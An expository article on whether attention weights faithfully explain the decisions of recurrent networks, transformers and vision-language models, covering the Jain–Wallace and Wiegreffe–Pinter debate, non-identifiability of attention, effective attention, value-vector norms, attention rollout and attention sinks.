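The remaining test checked whether the weights carry information that another model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and gave it fixed weights for averaging the words. If the original weights are arbitrary, they should help this network no more than the imitating model's weights do. The table gives F1 scores, with the imitating model trained at λ = 0.001.

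| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. With the original weights, it outperformed the BiLSTM with equal weights on all four datasets, though only barely on SST. The imitating model's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews.

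The imitating model for IMDB nevertheless reached 0.905 on its own. Its hidden states probably carry the sentiment to positions whose words have little to do with it, and a network that sees only the words can't recover it. That model would be as accurate as the original, but its heatmap would be a much poorer guide to the words that matter for the task.

Anaemia is the exception, with 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset, in which most patients have the chronic form and a handful of words identify it, so the imitating model's weights stayed closer to the original ones. Its divergence was about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere, which is a small difference to account for such a different result.

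The BiLSTM computed its weights after reading the whole text, so the weights can give the simple network some of that context. The test therefore shows that the weights contain information about the task, but not that they are faithful, meaning that the BiLSTM's own output depended on the highlighted words.

### What the two sides came to agree on

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that model-wide alternative heatmaps exist for some tasks, and write that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. Madsen and colleagues add that the imitating model, trained for an unusual goal, is no longer the standard model, so its heatmap is not a competing explanation of the original model's decisions. The imitating model is still evidence that a model can have a trained attention step and predict accurately even when the words its heatmap highlights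 are not the informative ones.

The critics also do not defend the conclusion that users draw. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) write in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that presenting attention scores as a heatmap over the input "can be misleading". In their example, 80% of the vector at the word "movie" comes from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good", so a large attention weight on that vector does not single out "movie".

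Jain had answered the 2019 criticism in a blog post, which he and Wiegreffe recount in their talk. He agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than a single heatmap, but asked why, in that case, people show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

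Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on whether the explanation is meant to be plausible or faithful. A plausible explanation need not be unique, because people can find several accounts convincing. For a faithful one, they consider Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness well defined and see value in looking for alternatives. But the demand covers both cases where several features are each enough for the decision and cases where several heatmaps correspond to the same dependence.

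In this example, a review contains the words "awful", "terrible" and "film", and the encoder doesn't mix words. Each position has a sentiment score, as in the example with "waste" and "was". The last column shows the output when a neutral word with a score of 0 replaces "awful" and the weights stay the same.

| | awful | terrible | film | Output | Output without "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
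| Sentiment score | −4 | −4 | 0 | | |
| Weights A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Weights B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The outputs are equal, but the model relies mainly on "awful" with weights A and mainly on "terrible" with weights B. Each heatmap is correct about its own computation, so if the model computed weights A, heatmap A is not wrong just because weights B would have given the same output. In this case Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument succeeds, and Jain's question has an answer, because the weights show which word the model used.

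With "waste" and "was", by contrast, the output depended on "waste" and not on "was" under either set of weights. A heatmap that highlights "was" is therefore misleading, and not one of several valid explanations, even if it shows exactly the weights that the model computed. It misleads because a weight on a position is not necessarily a weight on the word printed there, which would still be true if the weights were unique.

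Both situations can harm a user who is told that one feature was responsible, but in different ways. When several features suffice, the claim is true, but the user may wrongly conclude that the decision would have been different without that feature. A real model recomputes its attention weights when a word changes. If the neutral word gets the same attention score as "film", all three weights become one third and the output is 0.21, still a negative rating.

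Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a system that reads court documents and recommends whether to release a prisoner on bail. Suppose that either a mention of race or a list of earlier arrests would be enough for it to recommend detention. If a heatmap highlights only the arrests, a court checking for bias would not see that the mention of race was also sufficient. If the encoder has instead carried the mention of race into the hidden state of a neighbouring word, the heatmap may highlight that harmless word. This is more serious because the court then gets a false answer, not just an incomplete one, and has no reason to look further.

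In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) estimated how often an image has several regions that are each sufficient for a classifier's decision. They divided 50,000 photographs into 49 patches each and searched for small regions that kept at least 90% of a convolutional classifier's confidence when everything else was blacked out. In the most thorough search, 79% of the photographs had only one such region, and about 18% had two or more that shared no patches. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 regions per photograph, which is higher than these shares imply. Either way, often only one region is sufficient, but not always.

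Shitole and colleagues then asked 60 students to predict which of two partly covered photographs the classifier would recognise with more confidence. Students who saw a single heatmap, from either Grad-CAM or I-GOS, got 5.3 or 5.4 of 10 questions right, hardly better than guessing. Students who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions got 8.6 right. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), students who saw a single heatmap did slightly worse than those who saw no explanation. The difference was not significant, but the paper suggests that the heatmaps may have misled users into focusing on one explanation.

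These were not attention heatmaps. The diagram also showed how much confidence the classifier lost as patches were deleted, which is close to what the students were asked. Students who saw the sufficient regions without those losses scored significantly lower, so the gain came partly from showing the effects of deletion and not only from showing more than one region.

### How the debate branched

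*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews 28 works in the debate. Some researchers added evidence against attention as explanation, while others looked for the causes, asked people to judge heatmaps or questioned the standard of proof. Bibal and colleagues complain that these groups often did not cite one another and that they used different tasks and models, which makes their results hard to combine.

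Vashishth and colleagues (2019), whose work the survey describes, found that the answer depends on the task. They reported that with a single input text, as in sentiment classification, attention acts much like a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through. In translation, or when a model compares two texts, changing the learned weights made performance significantly worse. Most of the datasets in the 2019 dispute involve a single text, so neither side's results apply directly to translation or text comparison.

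Other researchers tried to make attention more reliable as an explanation. Several groups trained recurrent networks so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word, which should prevent cases like "waste" and "was". Others trained models to attend to the words that people had marked as important. The survey favours this approach where users need convincing explanations, but it also reports a reason for caution from Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who penalised models for attending to gendered words in biased data. The models still used those words, but the words no longer stood out in the heatmaps, and users wrongly believed the models were unbiased.

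On the interventionist theory of causation, a causal claim needs a surgical intervention, one that changes the supposed cause and nothing else that could affect the outcome. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that nobody can intervene on attention weights this way, because their effect can't be separated from the rest of the network. If they are right, swapping weights cannot refute a causal reading of a heatmap, but that reading has no support either. They leave room for non-causal explanations, such as answers to a why-question that depend on which contrast the asker has in mind.

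### The same question for current models

By 2023, the two sides had largely converged. Jain and Wiegreffe conclude that attention can be a faithful explanation in LSTMs under certain conditions, but is "no longer very useful" for explaining individual outputs. They note that a LLaMA language model with 40 layers and 40 heads computes about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Tasks have also moved from classifying a given text to answering general questions. Jain and Wiegreffe still consider attention important for studying how transformers work in general.

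Applied papers often present the matter as more settled. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention maps give "at least an (if not the) explanation" of a model's inner workings. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* relies on the same distinction to justify using attention scores for legal cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence came from BiLSTMs on four datasets, and they warned against generalising from it. By contrast, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that attention scores may not be able to identify explanations. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) proposes using attention as one component of established explanation methods, some of which already multiply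 attention weights by gradients.

Dangal and Shakya restate the question as whether attention drives a language model's behaviour or only describes it. In their experiments, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries improved the models' predictions, but increasing attention to punctuation and other function words did not improve them overall. They conclude that these words contribute through the content of their hidden states rather than the attention they receive. However, the control inserted other words at random positions, so the benefit may come partly from where the commas were placed rather than from the commas themselves.

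The demand for a unique explanation has reappeared in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reconstruct the algorithm inside a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed the function perfectly on its own, and each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they have the same purpose and level of detail but describe different computations. In one part of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

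Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are toys compared with language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate it. As one response, they consider accepting several explanations as long as each lets people predict or control the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the best explanation depends on what the person wants to do with it. If non-uniqueness alone disqualified an explanation, it would disqualify these circuits as well as attention heatmaps. Each circuit has at least passed a direct test by reproducing the behaviour with the rest of the network removed, whereas users are usually shown attention heatmaps that have not passed any comparable test.

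## Why a transformer's output does not fix its attention weights

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights one text at a time. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, in a transformer, alternative weights that give exactly the same output exist whenever the text is long enough. The paper calls a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The proof depends only on the sizes of the vectors in the computation.

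### Queries, keys and values

A transformer head derives three shorter vectors from the hidden state at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The head scores how heavily position i should count position j by taking the dot product of the query at i and the key at j and dividing it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights, which the head uses to average the value vectors.

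Stack the queries, keys and values of all d_s tokens as the rows of three tables, Q, K and V. The table of attention weights is then

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d_k)

and the weighted sums are A·V. Another learned table, H, expands each sum to the full width of the model. Brunner and colleagues write T for V·H, so the head's output is A·T. Their experiments use BERT-base, a language model that represents each token by 768 numbers and divides them among 12 heads. Each value vector therefore has d_v = 64 entries.

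### More tokens than dimensions

The table T has one row per token, but each row comes from a value vector with only d_v entries. At most d_v rows can therefore be linearly independent, and the rest are linear combinations of them. In BERT, d_v is 64, so a text of 512 tokens has at most 64 independent rows. A head could therefore put less weight on one token and still produce the same output, if its weights on other tokens changed to compensate.

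To see how much freedom this leaves, take the weights a for one position and add a list of changes x. The new output is

(a + x)·T = a·T + x·T

which equals the old one if x·T = 0. By a standard result of linear algebra, the changes that satisfy this equation form a space with d_s − rank(T) dimensions, where rank(T) is the number of independent rows. This space is called the null space, and it has at least d_s − d_v dimensions.

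The new weights must still add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0. This adds one more equation and leaves at least d_s − d_v − 1 dimensions. For BERT with 512 tokens, that is at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The weights must also stay positive, and because softmax never returns exactly 0, a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. The later layers then receive the same vectors as before, so the model's final output is identical.

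A head with three positions and values of a single number shows this in miniature. Let the values be 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give an output of 2, and so does every set of the form

(1/3 + λ, 1/3 − 2λ, 1/3 + λ)

because the changes cancel out: λ·1 − 2λ·2 + λ·3 = 0. As λ approaches −1/3, nearly all the weight is on the middle position. As λ approaches 1/6, the middle position has almost none and the outer two share the rest. The head can come as close to these extremes as one likes but can't reach them, since softmax weights are strictly positive. A heatmap could show the middle position as the brightest of the three or as blank, with the same output of 2.

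The same number of free directions can allow large or small changes in the weights. Suppose the head computes weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) instead, which give an output of 1.03. There is still one free direction, but the first weight can only vary between 0.97 and 0.985, because 1 is the lowest value and no mixture of 2 and 3 can replace it. Similarly, the word "diabetic" had to keep most of its weight in the calculation about discharge summaries because no other word could supply its evidence.

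### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that can't affect the output. They split each row of weights into a component that lies in the null space and a component at right angles to it, and keep only the second, which they call effective attention. In the three-value example, it is the multiple of (1, 2, 3) that gives the right output:

(2/14)·(1, 2, 3) = (1/7, 2/7, 3/7)

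The effective weights 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7 give the same output as before, 1/7 + 4/7 + 9/7 = 2, and every alternative set of attention weights has these same effective weights. But they add up to 6/7, so they are not proportions of a whole. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than 1, which makes them awkward to show as colours.

In BERT, the correlation between raw and effective attention was 1 for Wikipedia passages of up to 64 tokens, where the null space is empty, and fell as the passages got longer. Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in the fourth layer. Its raw weights were concentrated on BERT's formatting markers and on nearby words. Effective attention revealed a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away that refers to the same people as the verb's object. They warn against drawing general conclusions from a single example.

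In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compared standard and effective attention weights in BERT on five language tasks. They computed the null space for each of the model's 144 heads using singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table of numbers into independent components. A classifier then sorted the weight tables by their visual pattern. Some tables were dominated by vertical stripes, meaning that every token gives weight to the same few positions. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of these tables fell from 27.9% with standard attention to 11.5% with effective attention. The marker that separates sentences lost much of its weight in most tasks, but the marker at the start of the text did not.

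It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the texts themselves. In one of the five datasets, MRPC, the sentence pairs that Brunner and colleagues examined average 58 tokens. Raw and effective attention should be identical in most texts that short, yet Sun and Marasović report that vertical stripes fell from 31.8% to 13.0% on this dataset. Padding may be the reason. If Sun and Marasović padded shorter inputs to their maximum of 128 positions, the empty positions would have created free directions that the text alone did not have.

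### Efficient attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) wanted corrected weights that people can still read as proportions. They remove only changes that both preserve the output and add up to 0, so the corrected weights always add up to 1. They call the result efficient attention. In the three-value example, this means subtracting the part of the weights that lies along (1, −2, 1). Equal weights have no such part, so they remain (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and all other weights that produce an output of 2 become equal too.

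Efficient weights can be negative, contrary to another claim by Naim and Asher. In the same example, the weights (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) give an output of 1.11, and their efficient version is about (0.78, 0.33, −0.11). Naim and Asher's argument works for two positions. They then try to extend the result by adding one position at a time, but the earlier weights no longer have to add up to 1 once another is added. Brunner and colleagues had considered a similar variant and set it aside because they thought its meaning was unclear.

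Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, which are not transformers. Swapping in the efficient weights typically changed predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03 on four datasets. The method is designed to guarantee that predictions stay the same, apart from rounding. Naim and Asher argue that efficient attention can support faithful explanations because different efficient weights must produce different outputs. That is true of the attention step's output but not of the final prediction. A two-class classifier reduces that output to a single probability, so very different efficient weights can lead to the same prediction.

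Both corrections can also hide what the output depended on. Suppose the head in the example computed (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which again gives 2. If the middle value dropped from 2 to 0 and the weights stayed the same, the output would fall to 0.04. If the third value dropped from 3 to 0 instead, the output would only fall to 1.97. The raw weights reflect this difference, but effective attention makes the third position the brightest, and efficient attention colours all three equally. The part of the weights that each correction removes has no effect on the output for the values the head received, but it would have had one if any of those values had been different. A user who wants to know what would have changed the output therefore needs that part.

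### The limit set by the keys

In their proof, Brunner and colleagues take the weights as given and examine only how the head combines the values. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the head must also be able to compute the alternative weights from queries and keys. The table of scores, Q·Kᵀ, has d_s rows, but at most d_k of them are independent because each key has only d_k entries. Some alternative weights would need more than d_k independent rows, so no queries and keys of this size could produce them.

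The three-value example shows the effect when the queries and keys are also single numbers. If the keys are 1, 0 and 1, the two outer positions always get equal weights, so the output is 2 for every query, and changing the query produces all the alternative weights. If the keys are 1, 2 and 3, a query of 0 gives equal weights and an output of 2, but a positive query shifts weight towards the third position and raises the output, while a negative query lowers it. Equal weights are then the only ones the head can compute that give 2. The original proof gives one free direction in both cases.

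Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their objection on a one-layer transformer trained on IMDB film reviews, with keys of 64 entries. For reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative weight tables per review by making random changes that satisfied all the conditions in the original proof. None of the tables could have come from keys of that size. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests, though still not always unique.

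However, random changes are a weak test, because they are almost certain to break the limit even if many other alternatives stay within it. Counting the free quantities suggests that many do. For 128 tokens, a table whose rows each add up to 1 can vary in 128 × 127 = 16,256 independent ways, or 12,224 if the keys have 64 entries. Keeping the output the same at every position imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 conditions, which leaves 4,032 ways to change the weights, compared with 8,064 if the keys set no limit. This count too overstates what a particular model could do, because it lets all queries and keys vary freely, whereas a trained model computes them from the text with fixed parameters.

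### Redesigning the model

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two changes to the architecture. The simpler is to use smaller keys, which reduces the range of weights a head can compute. The more thorough is to enlarge the value vectors. In their standard model, each of the eight heads has values of 64 entries, and the model joins the heads' results into a vector of 512. In the redesigned model, each head has values of 512 entries, and the model adds the results. The weights should then be identifiable for texts of up to 512 tokens, but in a model trained on IMDB, the null space stayed empty only up to about 380 tokens. The researchers suggest that in longer texts, related words make some value vectors combinations of others.

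Neither shrinking the keys nor enlarging the values harmed accuracy on ten text classification datasets. On IMDB, the standard model with keys of 64 entries classified 80.3% of reviews correctly. It reached 88.4% with keys of a single entry, and 87.7% with keys of 64 entries but larger values. These were small models on fairly simple tasks, and the larger values gave the redesigned model more parameters. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that harder tasks could need larger keys.

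Later evidence supports that expectation. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained language models with 0.6 billion parameters and tested how well they found information in texts of about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens. Models with keys and values of 128 entries scored 31.3 out of 100 on average. Enlarging only the values to 512 entries left the score at 31.3, while enlarging only the keys raised it to 37.8. Both changes also halved the number of heads, and scores varied by several points between training runs. The study did not test keys smaller than 128 entries, but its results suggest that smaller keys would make a model worse at using long texts.

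An older argument against small heads is that they restrict what attention can compute. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* and proposed giving each head as many dimensions as the input has tokens. Making the value vectors that large would also, in most cases, remove the free directions, in which attention weights can change without changing the output. But this becomes impractical for the longest texts that models now accept.

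### Current long-context models

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with attention heads of size 128 that accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens. At that length, each row of attention weights has at least 1,048,576 − 128 − 1 = 1,048,447 free directions by the original count. Emptying the null space would require value vectors 8,192 times as long. But only 12 of the model's 48 layers compute softmax attention. The others use linear attention, which condenses the preceding text into a store of fixed size, so an ordinary attention heatmap covers only a quarter of the layers.

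The number of free directions depends on the model's design. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes models with attention heads of size 64. In half of the layers, each token can draw on up to 131,072 tokens, and in the other half, on at most 128. OpenAI also added a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on the tokens no longer have to add up to 1. This removes one equation and, at full length, leaves at least 131,008 free directions in the layers with the longer limit and at least 64 in the others.

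*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that accept about a million tokens but condense most of them into blocks before computing attention. In about half the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, each row has weights for at most 1,024 blocks and 128 recent tokens. Each block combines information from eight neighbouring tokens, so a heatmap of these weights could not single out a word in the older text. By the original count, a row with all 1,152 weights has at least 640 free directions, because the heads have size 512 and the softmax has a similar extra term.

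In this model, though, the same vectors serve as both keys and values, as in the example where both were 1, 2 and 3. Changing the query in some direction shifts weight towards vectors that lie further in that direction, and because the head averages those same vectors, its output moves too. For a given set of vectors, two queries that produce different weights therefore always produce different outputs, so the head's output determines its weights despite the 640 free directions. Whether a current model's weights are identifiable thus depends on how it computes its keys and values as well as on the length of the text.

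### Alternatives that the model does not compute

A heatmap can still accurately record the weights, because the software that draws it copies them from the computation instead of inferring them from the output. But the proof shows that different weights would not necessarily have produced a different output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the searches in recurrent models also applies here, because the proof does not show that the model would compute any of the alternative weights. Brunner and colleagues conclude that explanations based on attention "may be unwarranted" if the weights are not identifiable. They did not study how often people draw false conclusions from heatmaps.

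Unique attention weights would not make a heatmap faithful either. BERT's attention weights are generally identifiable for a review of 40 tokens, but Brunner and colleagues also found that its hidden states mix information from many words, as in the example of "waste" and "was".

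## What attention weights leave out

An attention weight scales one vector at one step of the computation. Its effect on the output also depends on what that vector contains and on what the rest of the model does with the result.

### Hidden states mix many words

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT's hidden states mix information from different words. They calculated the contribution of input word i to the hidden state at position j as

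c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

Here x_i is the vector of the input word and e_j is the hidden state. The numerator measures how strongly e_j responds to a very small change in x_i. The denominator adds up the responses to all the words, so the contributions to one hidden state sum to 1.

A word's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first of BERT's 12 layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be 1.7%, and a word still contributes far more than most others at its own position. But a heatmap of the last layer's weights colours each word by the weight on the hidden state at its position, and by this measure more than 85% of that hidden state typically comes from other tokens.

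In the first three layers, the input token at each position was always the largest single contributor to that position's hidden state. Another token contributed more at 18% of positions by the sixth layer, and at 30% in the last two layers. The nearest tokens contributed the most context in every layer, so a word highlighted in a heatmap may often mark roughly the right phrase.

Brunner and colleagues also found that hidden states keep a clear trace of their own word. They trained a linear function to turn each hidden state back into a word vector. In the last layer, the closest match in the text was the correct word for 93% of tokens. This supports labelling a position with its word, but it does not show that the later computation used the part of the hidden state that came from that word.

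### The size of the value vector

A transformer head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector may add very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij·f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the value vector at position j after the head's final transformation. They propose measuring the length of the whole product α_ij·f(x_j) instead of looking at α_ij alone.

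A study of BERT used 992 text samples from Wikipedia to compare attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply. In the head where these lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two tokens with the same weight could differ in size by a factor of thirteen. The marker that separates two passages often received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. Among ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

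BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them short vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06), so a heatmap of the weights would not show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained German-to-English transformers and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest attention weight. The alignment error rate is 0 when the matches agree perfectly with those that people marked. It was 29.8% in the best layer, and choosing the German word with the longest weighted vector instead reduced it to 25.0%.

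### The sign of a contribution

Attention weights are always positive, but the vectors they multiply can push the output in either direction. Suppose that a classifier adds up one number per word, and that a negative total means a negative review:

| | Weight | Effect of the value vector on the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| dreadful | 0.1 | −5 | −0.50 |
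| film | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −0.42, which gives a 40% probability that the review is positive. In a heatmap of the weights, "solid" is by far the brightest word, although it pushed the total slightly toward positive. "Dreadful" is as pale as "film", but it decided the classification, because without the contribution from its value vector the total would be +0.08 and the probability 52%.

Measuring the length of each contribution would put "dreadful" first, but would still not show whether either word raised or lowered the score of a given class. The same value vector may raise the score of one class and lower that of another, and a map with only one shade per word cannot show both effects.

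In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of value vectors in five open language models. They used the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The median cosine between ordinary tokens was about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral models and 0.4 in Gemma. The median between the first token, which often receives a large weight, and the others was −0.1 to −0.2, so the first token's contribution slightly opposes those of the other tokens. These angles describe vectors inside a head, so they don't measure how often a highlighted word pushes against the final decision.

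### One picture from many layers and heads

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each, so a single heatmap of one text can show only a selection or an average of the model's 16,128 tables of attention weights.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention weight. The rank correlation was 0.69 for the first layer, −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the last. Heatmaps from these layers would therefore differ greatly in how well they showed which words affected the prediction.

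Layers may also do different jobs. In Kobayashi and colleagues' translation models, early layers gave large weights to the source word that matched the last word written, and later layers to the one that matched the next word. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, reports that early and late layers tend to settle on the same image regions whatever the prompt, while the middle layers respond more to it.

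Much of the computation also bypasses attention. At each layer of a transformer, a residual connection adds the result of the attention step to the vector that was already there, so a word's information can pass from layer to layer without appearing in any attention weight. After the attention step, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention heatmaps don't show this either.

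### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace the last layer's weights back to the input words. It first averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. To allow for the residual connection, it mixes this table equally with the identity table I, in which every position gives all its weight to itself:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

It then multiplies the tables of all the layers together. For each input word, this adds up the values of all the paths from that word to the final position, where a path's value is the product of the numbers along it.

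Suppose that in the last layer of a two-layer model, the position that produces the answer puts all its weight on "was". In the first layer, "was" puts 0.9 of its weight on "waste" and 0.1 on itself. A heatmap of the last layer shows only "was". Rollout gives 0.275 to "was", 0.225 to "waste" and 0.5 to the answer position itself, which shows that "waste" was involved.

However, the ranking of the two words depends on the equal split between attention and the residual connection. Without the residual connection, the same weights would give 0.9 to "waste" and 0.1 to "was". A real model has no fixed split, because how much attention adds varies by layer and position.

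Rollout also treats every weight as a share of information passed on, so it ignores the size and sign of the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout's map is the same whichever class scores highest. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes along, not for what happens to the hidden states.

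On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71, only slightly above the correlation for the first layer's plain weights. On a DistilBERT model that rates film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with gradients instead, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. They advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions, and they warn that in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, rollout favours the start of the text unless the designer corrects for it.

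### Attention sinks in language models

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on an attention sink, a position that receives large weights but adds little to the output. In language models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, as did 78% of the heads in the 405B model. A token that receives this much weight is called an attention sink, and Mudarisov and colleagues found that its value vector was typically only 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one. With a weight of 0.8 and a vector a tenth of the usual length, the sink would contribute 0.08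 times the length of an ordinary value vector, while the other tokens could together contribute up to 0.2 times that length.

One head in Gemma 7B gives a large weight to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, which has the longest value vector. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the start marker, which has the shortest value vector, so the head changes very little. A user who saw a heatmap of this second case would conclude that the start of the text mattered, even though the head was effectively inactive.

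Designers can hide the first token in a heatmap. But if they then rescale the remaining weights, as Nexar's software does, a word that received only 2% of the head's weight may appear at full brightness.

Sinks are still useful to the model. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop hidden states from mixing too much and becoming too similar. In a small language model trained with the marker always in first position, removing it raised the loss, a measure of error in predicting text, from 2.69 to 7.56. The marker would therefore appear very important in a deletion test, because the model needs it as a place to put unused attention weight, even though it carries no information about the particular text.

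### Attention sinks in image heatmaps

Models that answer questions about images often have attention sinks among the image patches too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B received large weights whether the model was processing "knife", "cup" or another word. Blocking attention to these patches hardly affected performance, but blocking attention to the same number of random patches harmed it considerably.

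In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about small details in photographs where a box marks the object in question. They counted a patch outside the box as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image. In seven of the models, sinks held between 24% and 81% of that attention in the layer where they were strongest. Pixtral-12B had an average of one sink per image, which held about three quarters of the attention on the image.

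In four of the seven models, sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. When Zhang and colleagues altered the keys of these patches so that the patches attracted less weight, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the heatmaps changed greatly. The brightest patch was never on the object in question before the edit, but it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model.

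The weight on the object had not increased. Most of the weight taken from the sinks went to the sink in the text, and the object became the brightest region only because the sinks were no longer brighter. If someone asks about the colour of a scarf and the original heatmap highlights a patch of bare wall, they may conclude that the model overlooked the scarf and guessed, or that it used a clue on the wall. Both conclusions are doubtful, because the answers barely changed when weight was taken from the sinks.

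The same mistake affects software that uses heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues built a system that, when the model becomes uncertain, zooms in on the region with the most attention. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the zoomed region missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and 10% with the edited one.

However, a bright patch of background sometimes does matter. In most of Gemma-4's layers, a token can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens cannot reach the text's usual sink, and some image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have value vectors of ordinary size, and trying to remove the attention they attract changed the model's output much more than it did in the other models.

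Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe another exception in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. Some sinks arise in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it, and these carry a rough summary of the whole picture. In photographs of cats, the language model derived words strongly associated with cats from such patches. The model did well on questions about the whole scene when it received only these patches, but it did better on questions about local details without them. A patch of wall that appears bright on a heatmap may therefore have influenced the answer through its summary of the whole picture rather than through anything about the wall.

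### Heads whose weights do track what the model uses

Some heads have attention patterns that match what they contribute. Researchers usually establish this with ablation, switching off chosen heads and comparing the damage with that from switching off others. Kang and colleagues selected heads that gave substantial weight to the image but little of that weight to sinks. These heads tended to highlight the objects relevant to the question. Blocking their access to the image harmed LLaVA-1.5-7B more than blocking access for random heads, while blocking it for the unselected heads made little difference.

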